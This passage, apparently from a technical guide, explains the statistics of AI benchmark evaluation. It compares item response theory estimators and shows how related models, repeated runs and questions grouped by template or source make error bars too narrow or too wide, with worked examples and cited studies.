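Marginal maximum likelihood became the standard solution for school tests. It treats each test taker's ability as a random draw from an assumed distribution, usually a bell curve, and averages the probability of each test taker's set of responses over that distribution. This leaves only the item parameters to estimate. In practice, the program averages over a grid of ability values (Wu's group used 61). It alternates between calculating how probable each grid value is for each test taker and updating the item parameters. A separate step then estimates the abilities, taking the fitted item parameters as exact.

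Marginal maximum likelihood removes the pupils' parameters, which are the most numerous in a school test. For a table the size of MMLU-Pro, it removes 48 unknown abilities and leaves 24,514 item parameters, each still estimated as a single best value from 48 responses. With only two AI models and many items, it would give nearly the same doubled gap as the joint method.

The assumed bell curve of abilities can also be wrong. Suppose a benchmark has six weak AI models with θ = −2 and six strong ones with θ = 2. On an item with a = 2 and b = 0, all the weak models fail and all the strong ones succeed in 80% of simulated datasets. With the same a and b = 0.5, this happens in 72%. The two difficulties are hard to tell apart from the responses because no AI model has an ability in the range where the items differ. A program that assumes a bell curve still reports a difficulty, but that estimate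 depends more on the assumption than on the responses.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) places a prior on the item parameters too and produces a long series of random draws from the posterior for all the unknowns. Each estimate averages over an item's plausible difficulties instead of relying on the single best estimate, so the method avoids the doubling in the two-model example if the priors are right. With few AI models the priors matter a lot, because 8 or 12 responses are too few to outweigh them. The method can also fail if the evaluator stops the chain before it has covered the whole posterior. It is also slow. Wu's group needed 4.3 hours to collect only 200 draws on a simulated test with 6,250 items and 10,000 people.

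Variational inference took 385 seconds on the same test. It approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, such as a bell curve for each parameter, adjusted to be as close to the posterior as possible. Its accuracy depends on which simple distributions the program considers. When Wu and colleagues treated abilities and item parameters as independent given the responses, the estimates had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the true values. The correlation rose above 0.9 when they let the distribution of ability depend on the item parameters.

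Treating related parameters as independent also makes intervals too narrow. If two parameters have bell-shaped distributions with a correlation of 0.9 in the exact posterior, the best independent approximation gives each only 44% of its true standard deviation. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true value about 61% of the time.

The fast version in Wu's study also does worse with few test takers. It trains one neural network to convert any person's responses into a distribution over ability, which avoids fitting each person separately, but the network needed about 500 people to learn the task. With 100 people, MCMC and a slower variational version recovered the true values better, and the researchers recommend MCMC when data are scarce. All three benchmarks in the table above have well under 500 AI models.

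Variational programs also leave many settings to the user. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* fitted its one-parameter models with py-irt, an open-source program, using vague priors and 2,000 passes over the data. By then the quantity being optimised had levelled off, which suggests that the program had stopped improving its approximation, but the approximation could still be far from the true values. A recovery study should therefore use the same settings as the real analysis.

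PSN-IRT, the newest of the four methods, comes from *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It uses a pseudo-Siamese network, which is a pair of neural networks with separate weights. One network takes the identity of an AI model and outputs its ability, and the other takes the identity of an item and outputs its parameters. An item response equation combines these outputs into a probability of success, and training adjusts both networks until the probabilities fit the observed responses. The method doesn't need to assume that abilities follow a bell curve, and it can handle benchmarks with tens of thousands of items. But a network that receives only identities can learn nearly any value for each one, so in principle PSN-IRT has the same bias as joint maximum likelihood unless something in the training constrains the values.

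PSN-IRT also reports single values without intervals. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds intervals to an already trained network and checks them against responses left out of the fit. The intervals were well calibrated only when the method treated difficulty as uncertain and discrimination as known. A method can pass this check by predicting responses well even if its intervals for ability miss the true values. Treating discrimination as known is also a strong assumption for a benchmark with 48 AI models, where the standard error of a discrimination estimate is around 0.38.

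### Eighteen thousand simulated conditions

Jiang and colleagues compared these four methods. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks, so their simulated data kept features that convenient distributions lack, such as abilities that are skewed or fall into several clusters. They simulated response matrices under three common item response models and ran the estimators across 18,000 conditions. For each method, they examined whether the program could finish, how well it scaled to larger matrices, and how reliable its results were for rankings, predicted performance and the items.

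No method was reliable in every setting. Classical estimators, such as marginal maximum likelihood and MCMC, could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable methods finished, but they could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few AI models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. The unreliable rankings are more surprising, since thousands of items should determine an ability precisely. The rankings probably suffer because the two-parameter model weights each item by its estimated discrimination, so a few items with wildly overestimated discriminations can dominate the weighted count of correct answers.

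The simulated responses came from item response models, so shared source material or flawed questions cannot have caused the failures. Real benchmarks have those problems in addition to the ones Jiang's group found.

An evaluator with too many items for a classical program can use a random subset of them instead of switching to a faster program. In the setting of the first table, a random 1,000 of the 12,257 items would still determine a model's ability to within about 0.07. The parameters of those 1,000 items would be nearly as precise as before, since each item still has 48 responses. The loss in precision is small compared with most differences that evaluators want to detect.

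### From 25 to 1,000 AI models

Takayama and Shimizu measured how quickly errors shrink as the response matrix grows. Their method, a form of joint estimation, accepts both right-or-wrong results and the probability that a language model assigns to the correct option of a multiple-choice question. In the basic test, with 100 simulated AI models and 100 items, the method recovered the true values from either kind of data and from mixtures of the two. Probabilities gave the most precise estimates because, in the simulation, they varied less around the true chance of success than right-or-wrong results did.

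They then varied the number of AI models from 25 to 1,000 with 100 items, and the number of items from 25 to 1,000 with 100 AI models. With 100 or more AI models, the errors in difficulty and discrimination fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of AI models. The errors in ability fell in the same way as the number of items increased. Halving the error in an item's parameters therefore takes four times as many AI models, which are hard to get when an evaluator has already tested every suitable one.

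Better data can partly make up for having few AI models. When 100 models had right-or-wrong results, adding 50 models with probabilities gave slightly more precise item parameters than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong results. But adding right-or-wrong results to 100 models with probabilities made the item parameters worse at first, because the method gave the noisier results equal weight.

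Takayama and Shimizu point out that running the same AI model again does not create another independent respondent, though it is easier than finding a new model. Suppose 12 AI models have the same ability, and each has either a 90% or a 10% chance of success on an item, depending on whether it has learned one fact. Both cases are equally common, so the item's average success rate is 50%. The table shows the standard error of that rate under different designs.

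| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 12 AI models, one run each | 14.4 percentage points |
| 12 AI models, five runs each | 12.2 points |
| 12 AI models, unlimited runs | 11.5 points |
| 60 AI models, one run each | 6.5 points |

The item's difficulty depends on what share of AI models of the same ability know the fact, but more runs only show which of the 12 models know it.

The simulations leave this effect out. Each simulated AI model has exactly the chance of success that the two-parameter model gives it, and each cell of the table contains five independent results. If the abilities were known, five independent results from each of 100 AI models would give as much information about an item as one result from each of 500 AI models with the same spread of abilities. An evaluator with one run from each of 100 real AI models should expect larger errors than those in the simulation with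 right-or-wrong results.

Takayama and Shimizu also applied the method to MMLU, using 6,544 entries from two public leaderboards. Even with thousands of respondents, 3,697 of the 14,042 items had an estimated discrimination of zero. Such an item has no defined difficulty, because no point on the ability scale separates success from failure. Items with discriminations just above zero can have enormous estimated difficulties. For 22 AI models that appeared on both leaderboards, the typical standard error of ability within a subject was 0.175 when the item parameters were treated as exact and 0.239 when their uncertainty was included. Programs that estimate the item parameters first and then treat them as known omit this uncertainty.

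### Discriminations that do not replicate

With few AI models, the items that look most discriminating often have the largest errors. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains the extreme case, in which every AI model above some ability passes an item and every one below it fails. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Such a split happens easily by chance. If eight AI models have abilities evenly spaced from −1.75 to 1.75, an ordinary item with a = 1 and b = 0 splits them perfectly 22% of the time. For 16 AI models over about the same range, the figure is 2%.

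The study tested for this problem on real data. It randomly split its AI models into two halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each half, and picked the 25 items with the highest discriminations in one half. It then measured how much of that discrimination the same items kept in the other half. On average over 10 splits, they kept 28% on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of whether AI models refuse harmful requests.

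Some loss is unavoidable when an evaluator picks the highest of many uncertain estimates. Suppose all 520 AdvBench items had a true discrimination of 1, and estimates from each half of the 192 AI models had normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.27. The 25 items with the highest estimates in one half would average 1.56 in that half and 1.00 in the other, keeping 64% of their estimated discrimination. Keeping only 28% suggests much larger errors, probably from items that split the AI models almost perfectly and items that almost every AI model passes.

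The researchers then added a prior that discourages extreme discriminations and another for the items' locations. The top 25 items now kept 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench, while most of the other parameters hardly changed. This is good evidence that the worst estimates had been artefacts, but it doesn't show that the new ones are accurate, because a prior strong enough to set every discrimination to 1 would raise both figures to 100%. An evaluator could simulate 192 AI models with known discriminations and choose the prior strength that brings the estimates closest to the true values.

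More complicated item response models need even more AI models. The safety study also tried adding a floor to each item's curve, to account for AI models that succeed by luck, and then a ceiling as well. A curve with both can match any curve with only a floor, so its best fit cannot be worse. Yet on several benchmarks the program found a worse fit, so it had failed to find the best parameters. It was estimating up to about 5,000 parameters from about 170 AI models.

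Other stability checks are much easier to pass. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) used MCMC to fit item difficulties to the responses of 12 AI models, then refitted them 12 times, each time leaving out one AI model. The average correlation between the original and refitted difficulties was at least 0.97 on every benchmark. But each refit reuses 11 of the 12 original responses to each item. If all items were equally hard and the number of AI models solving each one varied only by chance, those numbers would still have a correlation of √(11/12), about 0.96, between the full set of AI models and the reduced one. A result of 0.97 is therefore compatible with very imprecise difficulty estimates.

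### Related AI models

A response matrix can contain far fewer independent respondents than rows. Developers release several sizes and versions of one AI model, and other companies build new models from published ones. These related models share much of their training data, so they may get the same questions right and make the same mistakes more often than their abilities alone would explain.

Of the 192 AI models in the safety study, 36 are from Alibaba's Qwen family, and 88 come from the four developers with the most entries. Some AI models from different developers are also related, such as those from DeepSeek, Nous Research and NVIDIA that build on Meta's Llama. Two entries appear to be the same AI model under different names. When the researchers collected responses again, the two disagreed with each other on 8.0% to 9.4% of items, less often than either disagreed with its own earlier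 responses.

Even a modest correlation between the results of related AI models can remove most of the information they provide. If the results of m related models on an item have a correlation of r beyond what ability explains, they provide as much information about the item's success rate as m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent models. If r is 0.2, the 36 Qwen models would count as 4.5 independent models, and the 88 models from the four largest developers as about 17. The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the real correlation may differ between families and kinds of item.

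The MMLU analysis provides some evidence of family effects. For questions on high-school government and politics, Takayama and Shimizu plotted each AI model's estimated ability against the average probability it assigned to the correct answer. The points formed separate curved bands, and models derived from Mistral made up most of the upper one. The bands nearly merged when the researchers weighted each question by its discrimination, but they explain that the fitting method forces these weighted averages to line up with ability. The merging is therefore not evidence that the families respond alike.

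Their standard error formulas assume that different AI models are independent, which they warn may not hold for related models. The random halves in the safety study have a similar weakness. Qwen models can fall in both halves, so an item that mainly separates Qwen from other models looks highly discriminating in both. Evaluators can make the check stricter by putting each model family entirely in one half. In a recovery study, they can give simulated relatives a shared tendency to pass or fail particular items and measure how far the coverage of the usual intervals falls.

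## Repeated runs and grouped questions: when a score's error bars are wrong

When AI models or test items are related, a response matrix contains less information than its number of rows (models) and columns (items) suggests. This affects even a plain percentage score, which uses no latent-trait model. The usual error bar treats every result as an independent trial, so if an evaluator asks each question ten times, or writes ten versions of it, the interval can be several times too narrow. The same interval can also be too wide, depending on the quantity being estimated.

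### Three ways to repeat an evaluation

Suppose a mathematics benchmark has 50 word problems, made from 10 templates with five variants each. A template is a problem with blanks for names and numbers. It is one kind of source, meaning anything that several items have in common, such as a reading passage or a software repository. An evaluator could repeat this evaluation in three ways:

- Run the same 50 questions again. The target quantity is the AI model's average chance of success on these 50 questions.
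- Write five new variants of each of the same 10 templates. The target is the average over all possible variants of these templates.
- Write 10 new templates with five variants each. The target is the average over all templates of this kind.

One score can serve as an estimate of all three targets, but its variance is different for each. Let B be the variance in success rates between templates, Q the variance between variants of one template, and W the average variance of a single answer to a fixed question, which is the average of p(1 − p) for success probabilities p. Suppose the AI model succeeds half the time overall, with B = 0.10, Q = 0.05 and W = 0.10. These add up to 0.25, the variance of a fair coin toss. With R runs of each question, the standard deviation of the score in percentage points is:

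| What changes in the repetition | Variance of the score | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | W/(50R) | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Variants and answers | Q/50 + W/(50R) | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Templates, variants and answers | B/10 + Q/50 + W/(50R) | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| Binomial formula, for comparison | 0.25/(50R) | 7.1 | 2.2 |

The binomial formula is wrong for all three targets. With one run, it overstates the error for the same questions and understates it for new templates.

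Even a reworded question can count as a new variant. In *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, Jo and Wilson (2025) describe benchmark construction as sampling in two stages, first a question and then a phrasing. They compared original benchmark questions with reworded versions for seven open-source AI models on eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, the original wording gave a systematically different score, by up to 15 points in either direction. Shifts that large fit their point that errors caused by phrasing don't cancel out across a benchmark.

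### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

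NIST's *New Report*, a web page about the report, compares the resulting intervals. The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. Its intervals are valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two AI models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on the same data. Someone choosing a system for a fixed list of tasks may care about benchmark accuracy, but a claim about skill at science requires generalized accuracy.

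Keller and colleagues also tried generalized linear mixed models, which include versions of the one-parameter model that treat item difficulties as random draws from a distribution. On simulated and real data, these models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals. The intervals are narrower because the models make more assumptions, and NIST claims this added precision only for well-specified models.

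The mixed models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency across repeated runs of the same question. AI models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. On the tables task, their answers to each question were more consistent, but their success varied more between questions. Extra runs would therefore improve precision more on the fallacies task, and extra questions would improve it more on the tables task.

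Generalized accuracy is still ambiguous when questions share sources. "Similar questions" could mean new variants of the old templates or new templates, and in the table above the standard deviation is twice as large for new templates as for new variants. The simplest interval is valid for generalized accuracy only if the questions are independent draws, so it is not valid when several questions are variants of one template.

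### Fixed questions of unequal difficulty

A short proof shows why the binomial formula overstates the error for a fixed set of questions. Let pᵢ be the AI model's chance of success on question i, and suppose its answers to the n questions are independent. Each answer has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the variance of the score is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) divided by n. If the pᵢ have mean p̄ and variance V, the average of pᵢ² is p̄² + V. The variance of the score is therefore

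[p̄(1 − p̄) − V] / n

The binomial formula leaves out V. Since V can't be negative, the true variance is never larger than the binomial variance, and the two are equal only if the AI model has the same chance of success on every question.

Suppose an AI model has a 90% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly and a 10% chance on each of 50 others. The mean chance p̄ is 0.5, and the variance V of the chances across questions is 0.16. If the evaluator reruns the same 100 questions, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.09/100), or 3 points, while the binomial formula gives 5. If the evaluator instead draws 100 new questions independently each time from a large pool with the same mix, the number of easy questions also varies. This adds V/n to the variance, which makes the binomial formula correct.

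In a recovery study of this example, the binomial 95% interval contains the true value about 99.9% of the time if the evaluator keeps the same items in every repetition and takes the average chance of success on those items as the true value. Coverage is about 95% if the evaluator draws new items each time and uses the average over all items instead.

### Ten runs of 50 questions

Ten runs of the 50 word problems give 500 answers, but the binomial formula treats these as independent trials, which they are not. It gives a standard error of 2.2 points. The true standard error for new templates is 10.6 points, almost five times as large. Unlimited runs would only lower it to 10.5, because more runs reduce only the variance that comes from inconsistent answers.

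*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) explains that treating repeated runs as independent can also make a meaningless difference look highly significant. Suppose two AI models answer the same 30 questions. The first does better on four, the second does better on one, and they tie on the rest. A test that compares 4 with 1 gives a p-value of 0.38. If each model repeated its answers exactly in all ten runs, the extra runs would add no information, but comparing 40 with 10 would give a p-value of about 0.00002. Repeated runs are common for small benchmarks. In autumn 2025, for example, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index ran each of the 30 questions from AIME25, a mathematics competition, ten times.

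*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on real results. Sixteen AI models attempted 99 recent programming problems from the site LeetCode, five times with each of two prompts. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% with the more detailed prompt. Pooling its 495 answers gives a 95% interval 8.6 points wide, but the interval should be 18.2 points wide for its score on new problems and 4.1 for its score on the same 99. For the median model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same ones.

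They checked these intervals with a recovery study. For each of three AI models, they drew 99 success probabilities from a distribution matched to that model's results, simulated five runs of each problem, and repeated this 1,000 times. The pooled 95% interval contained the average over all potential problems in only 60% to 72% of datasets, but it contained the average for the 99 simulated problems nearly every time. They also tested a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the evaluation by drawing from the existing results at random with replacement. When the bootstrap drew whole problems first and then runs within each problem, its intervals contained the average over all problems about 95% of the time.

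More runs would not have helped much, because the AI models were already fairly consistent. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of problems. Unlimited runs would narrow the interval for new problems by 14% for the median AI model and by 23% at most. Two or three runs are still useful, because one run isn't enough to measure how much of the variance comes from inconsistent answers. These percentages depend on the benchmark and on the temperature, a setting that controls how random an AI model's output is. The temperature was fairly low here.

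*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an Anthropic researcher's guide to evaluation statistics, works out a case where repetition helps more. If questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, unlimited runs remove two-thirds of the variance. Setting the temperature to zero would remove the same randomness without repeated runs, but on true-or-false questions it would triple the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The AI model would always give its more likely answer, so it would get each question either always right or always wrong. The variance would then equal the total variance of a single run at the original temperature, and further runs could not reduce it.

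Language models that grade answers are often just as repetitive. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one language model were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on the VerifyBench test set.

Scores from repeated runs can also vary more than they would if answers were independent. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of the same 95 tool-use tasks in LiveMCPBench. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. A language model graded the results and wrote new criteria for each task in every run, which added to the spread. Even with this grader, if results were independent from task to task, the standard deviation could be at most 4.7 points, and only if all tasks were equally hard. The excess could be due to chance. But if the tasks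 differed much in difficulty, the maximum would be lower, and something probably affected many tasks in the same run, such as a failing tool. In that case, even the interval for the same questions must be calculated from the variation between whole runs.

### The design effect

The design effect shows how much grouping costs when an evaluator wants to generalise to new sources. Suppose each result has variance s², and any two results from the same source have correlation ρ. The sum of m results from one source has a variance of ms² from the results themselves plus m(m − 1)ρs² from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

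(s²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Averaging over several independent sources divides this variance by the number of sources but doesn't change the factor in brackets, which is called the design effect. The correlation ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between sources.

In the word-problem benchmark, ρ is 0.10/0.25 = 0.4 and the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, so the effective number of items is 50/2.6, or about 19. Adding variants can't raise this above 10/0.4 = 25, because the benchmark would still have only 10 templates. The 500 answers from ten runs are equivalent to only about 22 independent trials.

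The formula comes from survey research, where people from one neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work.

This effect can be large in AI benchmarks. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The intraclass correlation averages 0.896 across 30 AI models, which gives a design effect of about 40. The full set of questions therefore gives about as much information as 130 independent ones. At an accuracy of 75%, accounting for the grouping widens the 95% interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points.

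The intraclass correlation also depends on how the evaluator scores the answers. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example from the reading test SQuAD 2.0, whose development set has 11,873 questions about 1,204 paragraphs. For each question, a numerical score measured how strongly a language model favoured "no answer" over its best answer. The correlation of these scores within paragraphs was close to zero, but recording only whether each score was in the top 10% raised it to 0.064, well above what shuffled data produced. Safety evaluations often turn numerical scores into yes-or-no results in this way, so an estimate of ρ for the original scores may miss the grouping entirely.

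### Clustered standard errors

Much of the current advice on grouped questions in AI evaluation comes from Miller's guide, which recommends clustered standard errors. Social scientists already used these errors, and they don't require a separate estimate of ρ. To calculate one, the evaluator subtracts the overall average from each result and adds up the differences within each source. The evaluator then squares each source's total, adds the squares together, takes the square root, and divides by the number of questions.

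Suppose an AI model answers five questions on each of four passages and gets 5, 4, 1 and 0 right. Its average score is 0.5, or 2.5 right answers per passage, and the four passages differ from that by 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −2.5. The squares of these differences add up to 17, so the clustered standard error is √17/20, or about 21 percentage points. The binomial formula, which treats the questions as independent, gives 11 points. If the model had done about equally well on every passage, the clustered standard error would have been much smaller.

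Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic's models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column is calculated from the ratio of the two errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Sources | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective number of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
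| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but for estimating an average score, they are equivalent to fewer independent questions. This is because DROP has fewer passages and its results are more alike within a passage.

Comparing two AI models on the same questions is often easier than measuring either one, since they tend to do badly on the same questions. Miller therefore recommends analysing the difference between their results on each question and clustering those differences by source. Some rankings are still uncertain. In the LeetCode study, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring AI models were statistically indistinguishable, even though each comparison used the same problems. *DiagnosticIQ* tested the four closest pairs of top models rule by rule, and none of the differences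 was significant at the 5% level.

Clustered standard errors are reliable only with many sources. The scores' differences from the overall average always sum to zero, so with a single source the formula gives a standard error of zero. With two equally large sources, the standard error depends only on the difference between their average scores, which may be small by chance.

### Simulated benchmarks with few questions

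In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulation to test how common intervals perform on small benchmarks. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score when there are enough independent questions. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from 0 to 1. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 datasets each with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, for a total of 80,000 datasets per experiment.

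With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. Much of the problem occurs when the true accuracy is near 0% or 100%. An AI model with a true accuracy of 98% gets all 100 questions right 13% of the time, and the interval then runs from 100% to 100%. The same problem occurs when a safety test finds no harm. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that moves the centre towards 50%, contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every test size, as did a Bayesian interval with a prior that makes all accuracies equally likely.

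The next simulation used grouped questions. Each group had its own success probability, scattered around the AI model's overall accuracy, and the amount of scatter varied between datasets. Clustered standard errors gave intervals with too little coverage when there were few questions, and so did every method that ignored the groups. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at all dataset sizes.

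This test favours the Bayesian method, because the simulated accuracies and the scatter came from the same distributions that the method uses as its prior. As in simulation-based calibration, this match guarantees correct average coverage if the computation is accurate. Bowyer's group therefore also simulated accuracies from three other distributions, concentrated around 50%, 83% and 17%, and ran simulations with the accuracy fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. The grouped Bayesian model's coverage stayed close to ideal.

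That check did not test the other half of the prior, the scatter between groups, which all of these grouped simulations still drew from the distribution that the Bayesian method assumes. That distribution tends to produce strong grouping, with an intraclass correlation above 0.5 in 63% of simulated datasets. Miller's figures for MGSM imply a value of about 0.28, and only about 8% of the simulated datasets would have one that low. With few groups, the data provide little information about the scatter, so this part of the prior has a large influence, and the Bayesian intervals may well be too wide on weakly grouped benchmarks. The finding that clustered standard errors fail is more secure because they don't use the prior, though the size of the failure also depends on how strongly the simulated questions were grouped.

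Bowyer's group knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian method for small grouped datasets, but Anglin found one that works reasonably well in a milder case. The simulations used a classifier that was right 90% of the time on texts by 5 to 50 people, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. The method replaces the number of texts with the effective number, then reduces that further to allow for the small number of people. With five people, the second step halves it. For samples of 20 people with about 30 texts each, one such interval had 93.0% coverage without the second step and 94.7% with it.

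### Real results from few sources

Simulated groups may not resemble real templates or repositories. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, avoids this problem by resampling real results. The true value is an AI model's score on a large pool of problems, which is known exactly because the model has already answered them all. Qiu repeatedly draws a small benchmark from the pool and checks how often the interval computed from it contains the score for the whole pool. The dependence between results therefore comes from real templates rather than an assumed distribution.

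The main pool comes from GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics problems into templates. Qiu took 20 variants of each of 250 templates and had a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answer each variant 64 times. Qiu then drew 1,000 benchmarks of 100 problems for each design in the table. The standard deviations are for pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt.

| Design | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, usual 95% interval | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
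|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

All four designs have 100 problems and the same mix of difficulty levels, and the usual interval is about 13.5 points wide in each. But with 10 templates the score varies more than three times as much as with 100, so the interval misses the true score about half the time. Resampling whole templates, which serves the same purpose as clustered standard errors, helps a lot, but with only 10 templates the interval still misses the true score too often.

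The intraclass correlation was about 0.74, so extra variants of the same template added little information. With 20 templates, going from five to ten variants of each would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

The simple design effect predicts that the standard deviation with 10 templates will be √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.8 times that with 100 templates, but on data held back for the test the ratio was 3.52. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates. The 100-template design used a large share of the available ones, so its score varied less than the formula assumes, which is also why its coverage was 99%. When Qiu corrected for the limited supply, the predicted ratio was 3.49.

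### Borrowing the correlation from earlier results

An evaluator with few sources can estimate ρ from other data. Qiu estimated it from a pilot with templates based on 15 other questions, then multiplied the width of the usual interval by the square root of the resulting design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for the designs with 50, 20 and 10 templates. The pilot took 2,560 answers, more than the 1,600 needed for one evaluation of 100 problems, so the method is worthwhile only if the evaluator reuses the estimate or already has suitable results.

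Qiu drew 40-task benchmarks from SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 software tasks come from 12 repositories, and used the public results of 129 submissions, most of them AI models combined with agent software. Grouping by repository matters much less than grouping by template. The median intraclass correlation was 0.034, and it fell to 0.012 after Qiu adjusted for task difficulty. Drawing 20 tasks from each of two repositories still raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 points to 9.0, so the 40 tasks were only as informative as about 26 random ones. When all 40 came from one repository, the usual interval's coverage fell from 95% to 83%.

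Results from 10 randomly chosen earlier submissions predicted the typical increase in standard deviation to within 3% when the tasks came from two or more repositories, and three submissions did nearly as well. Widening the intervals with these estimates brought coverage to 94% or 95%, even with a single repository, because the earlier submissions contain information about differences between repositories that the small benchmark lacks. Resampling whole repositories gave 53% coverage with two repositories. With one, there was nothing to resample, so coverage was 0%.

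The estimate describes a typical submission; intraclass correlations for individual submissions ranged from about 0.007 to 0.073. Wider intervals also don't remove bias. Picking repositories at random without regard to their size lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points, because the mix of tasks no longer matched the full benchmark.

The correction failed for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. On GSM-Symbolic, coverage after widening was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. Estimates of ρ from different pilots ranged from 0 to 0.61, so the pilots may have been too small, but Qiu couldn't rule out that the formula is incomplete. An earlier version of the test gave higher coverage, 87% and 80%, but in it, easier and harder templates based on the same original question could end up on both sides of the split between pilot and test data. Splitting related items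 this way can make a recovery test look too favourable.

Qiu's last test used the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, which has no labelled sources. Qiu grouped its problems by subject and difficulty level and drew each small benchmark from only 12 of the 35 groups. The usual interval covered the true score 58% of the time, and widening it by the design effect raised this to 95%. When every draw had the same mix of subjects and levels, the usual interval covered the true score 99% of the time without widening, so the extra variance had come from the changing mix. The 95% coverage is therefore not evidence that problems in a group share a source. Qiu recommends fixing the mix first, and then estimating ρ only for sources that would still change in a new version of the benchmark.

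## Dependence between items that ability does not explain

A latent-trait model accounts for some of the grouping that makes a percentage score uncertain. If every problem from one template is hard, the latent-trait model assigns each a high difficulty and predicts that most AI models will fail them all. For the same reason, Qiu's estimate of the correlation within software repositories fell after an adjustment for task difficulty. Local independence fails only when results stay correlated among AI models of the same ability.

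Evaluators look for such correlations in the residuals. A residual is an AI model's score on an item (1 for success, 0 for failure) minus its probability of success under the fitted latent-trait model. If that probability is 0.7 and the AI model fails the item, the residual is −0.7.

### What items share besides ability

Items from one template or passage often share an obstacle, as in the earlier example of a misread passage. A second ability can similarly link results across a larger group of items. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight language models on six benchmarks. They compared six statistical models, ranging from one with a single general ability to one that added a separate, correlated ability for each benchmark. Some items remained correlated beyond what any of the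 six explained. Dependence can also be negative. Results on IFEval, which tests whether AI models follow exact instructions, were less closely related to results on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, than the statistical models predicted. The researchers suggest that some training practices may improve results on one and worsen results on the other.

Leaked questions create dependence because an AI model that trained on one has probably seen the rest. Suppose half of the AI models of equal ability have seen a leaked set and get 90% of it right, while the other half get 50%. The average is 70%, and the residuals on any two leaked questions have a covariance of 0.04 and a variance of 0.21 each, so their correlation is 0.19.

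When the same judge grades every item, its errors can be mistaken for ability. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) fitted a two-parameter model to verdicts from GPT-5.5, which checked each response against a list of criteria. Their method assumes that the verdicts are independent once the quality of the response is fixed. But for example, a judge that is lenient towards long answers will make several errors in the same direction on one response. The researchers tested their method by predicting each verdict from the others on the same response. For a given criterion, the prediction ranked a passing response above a failing one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in quality between responses would produce that result, but so would a judge bias that affects several verdicts on the same response.

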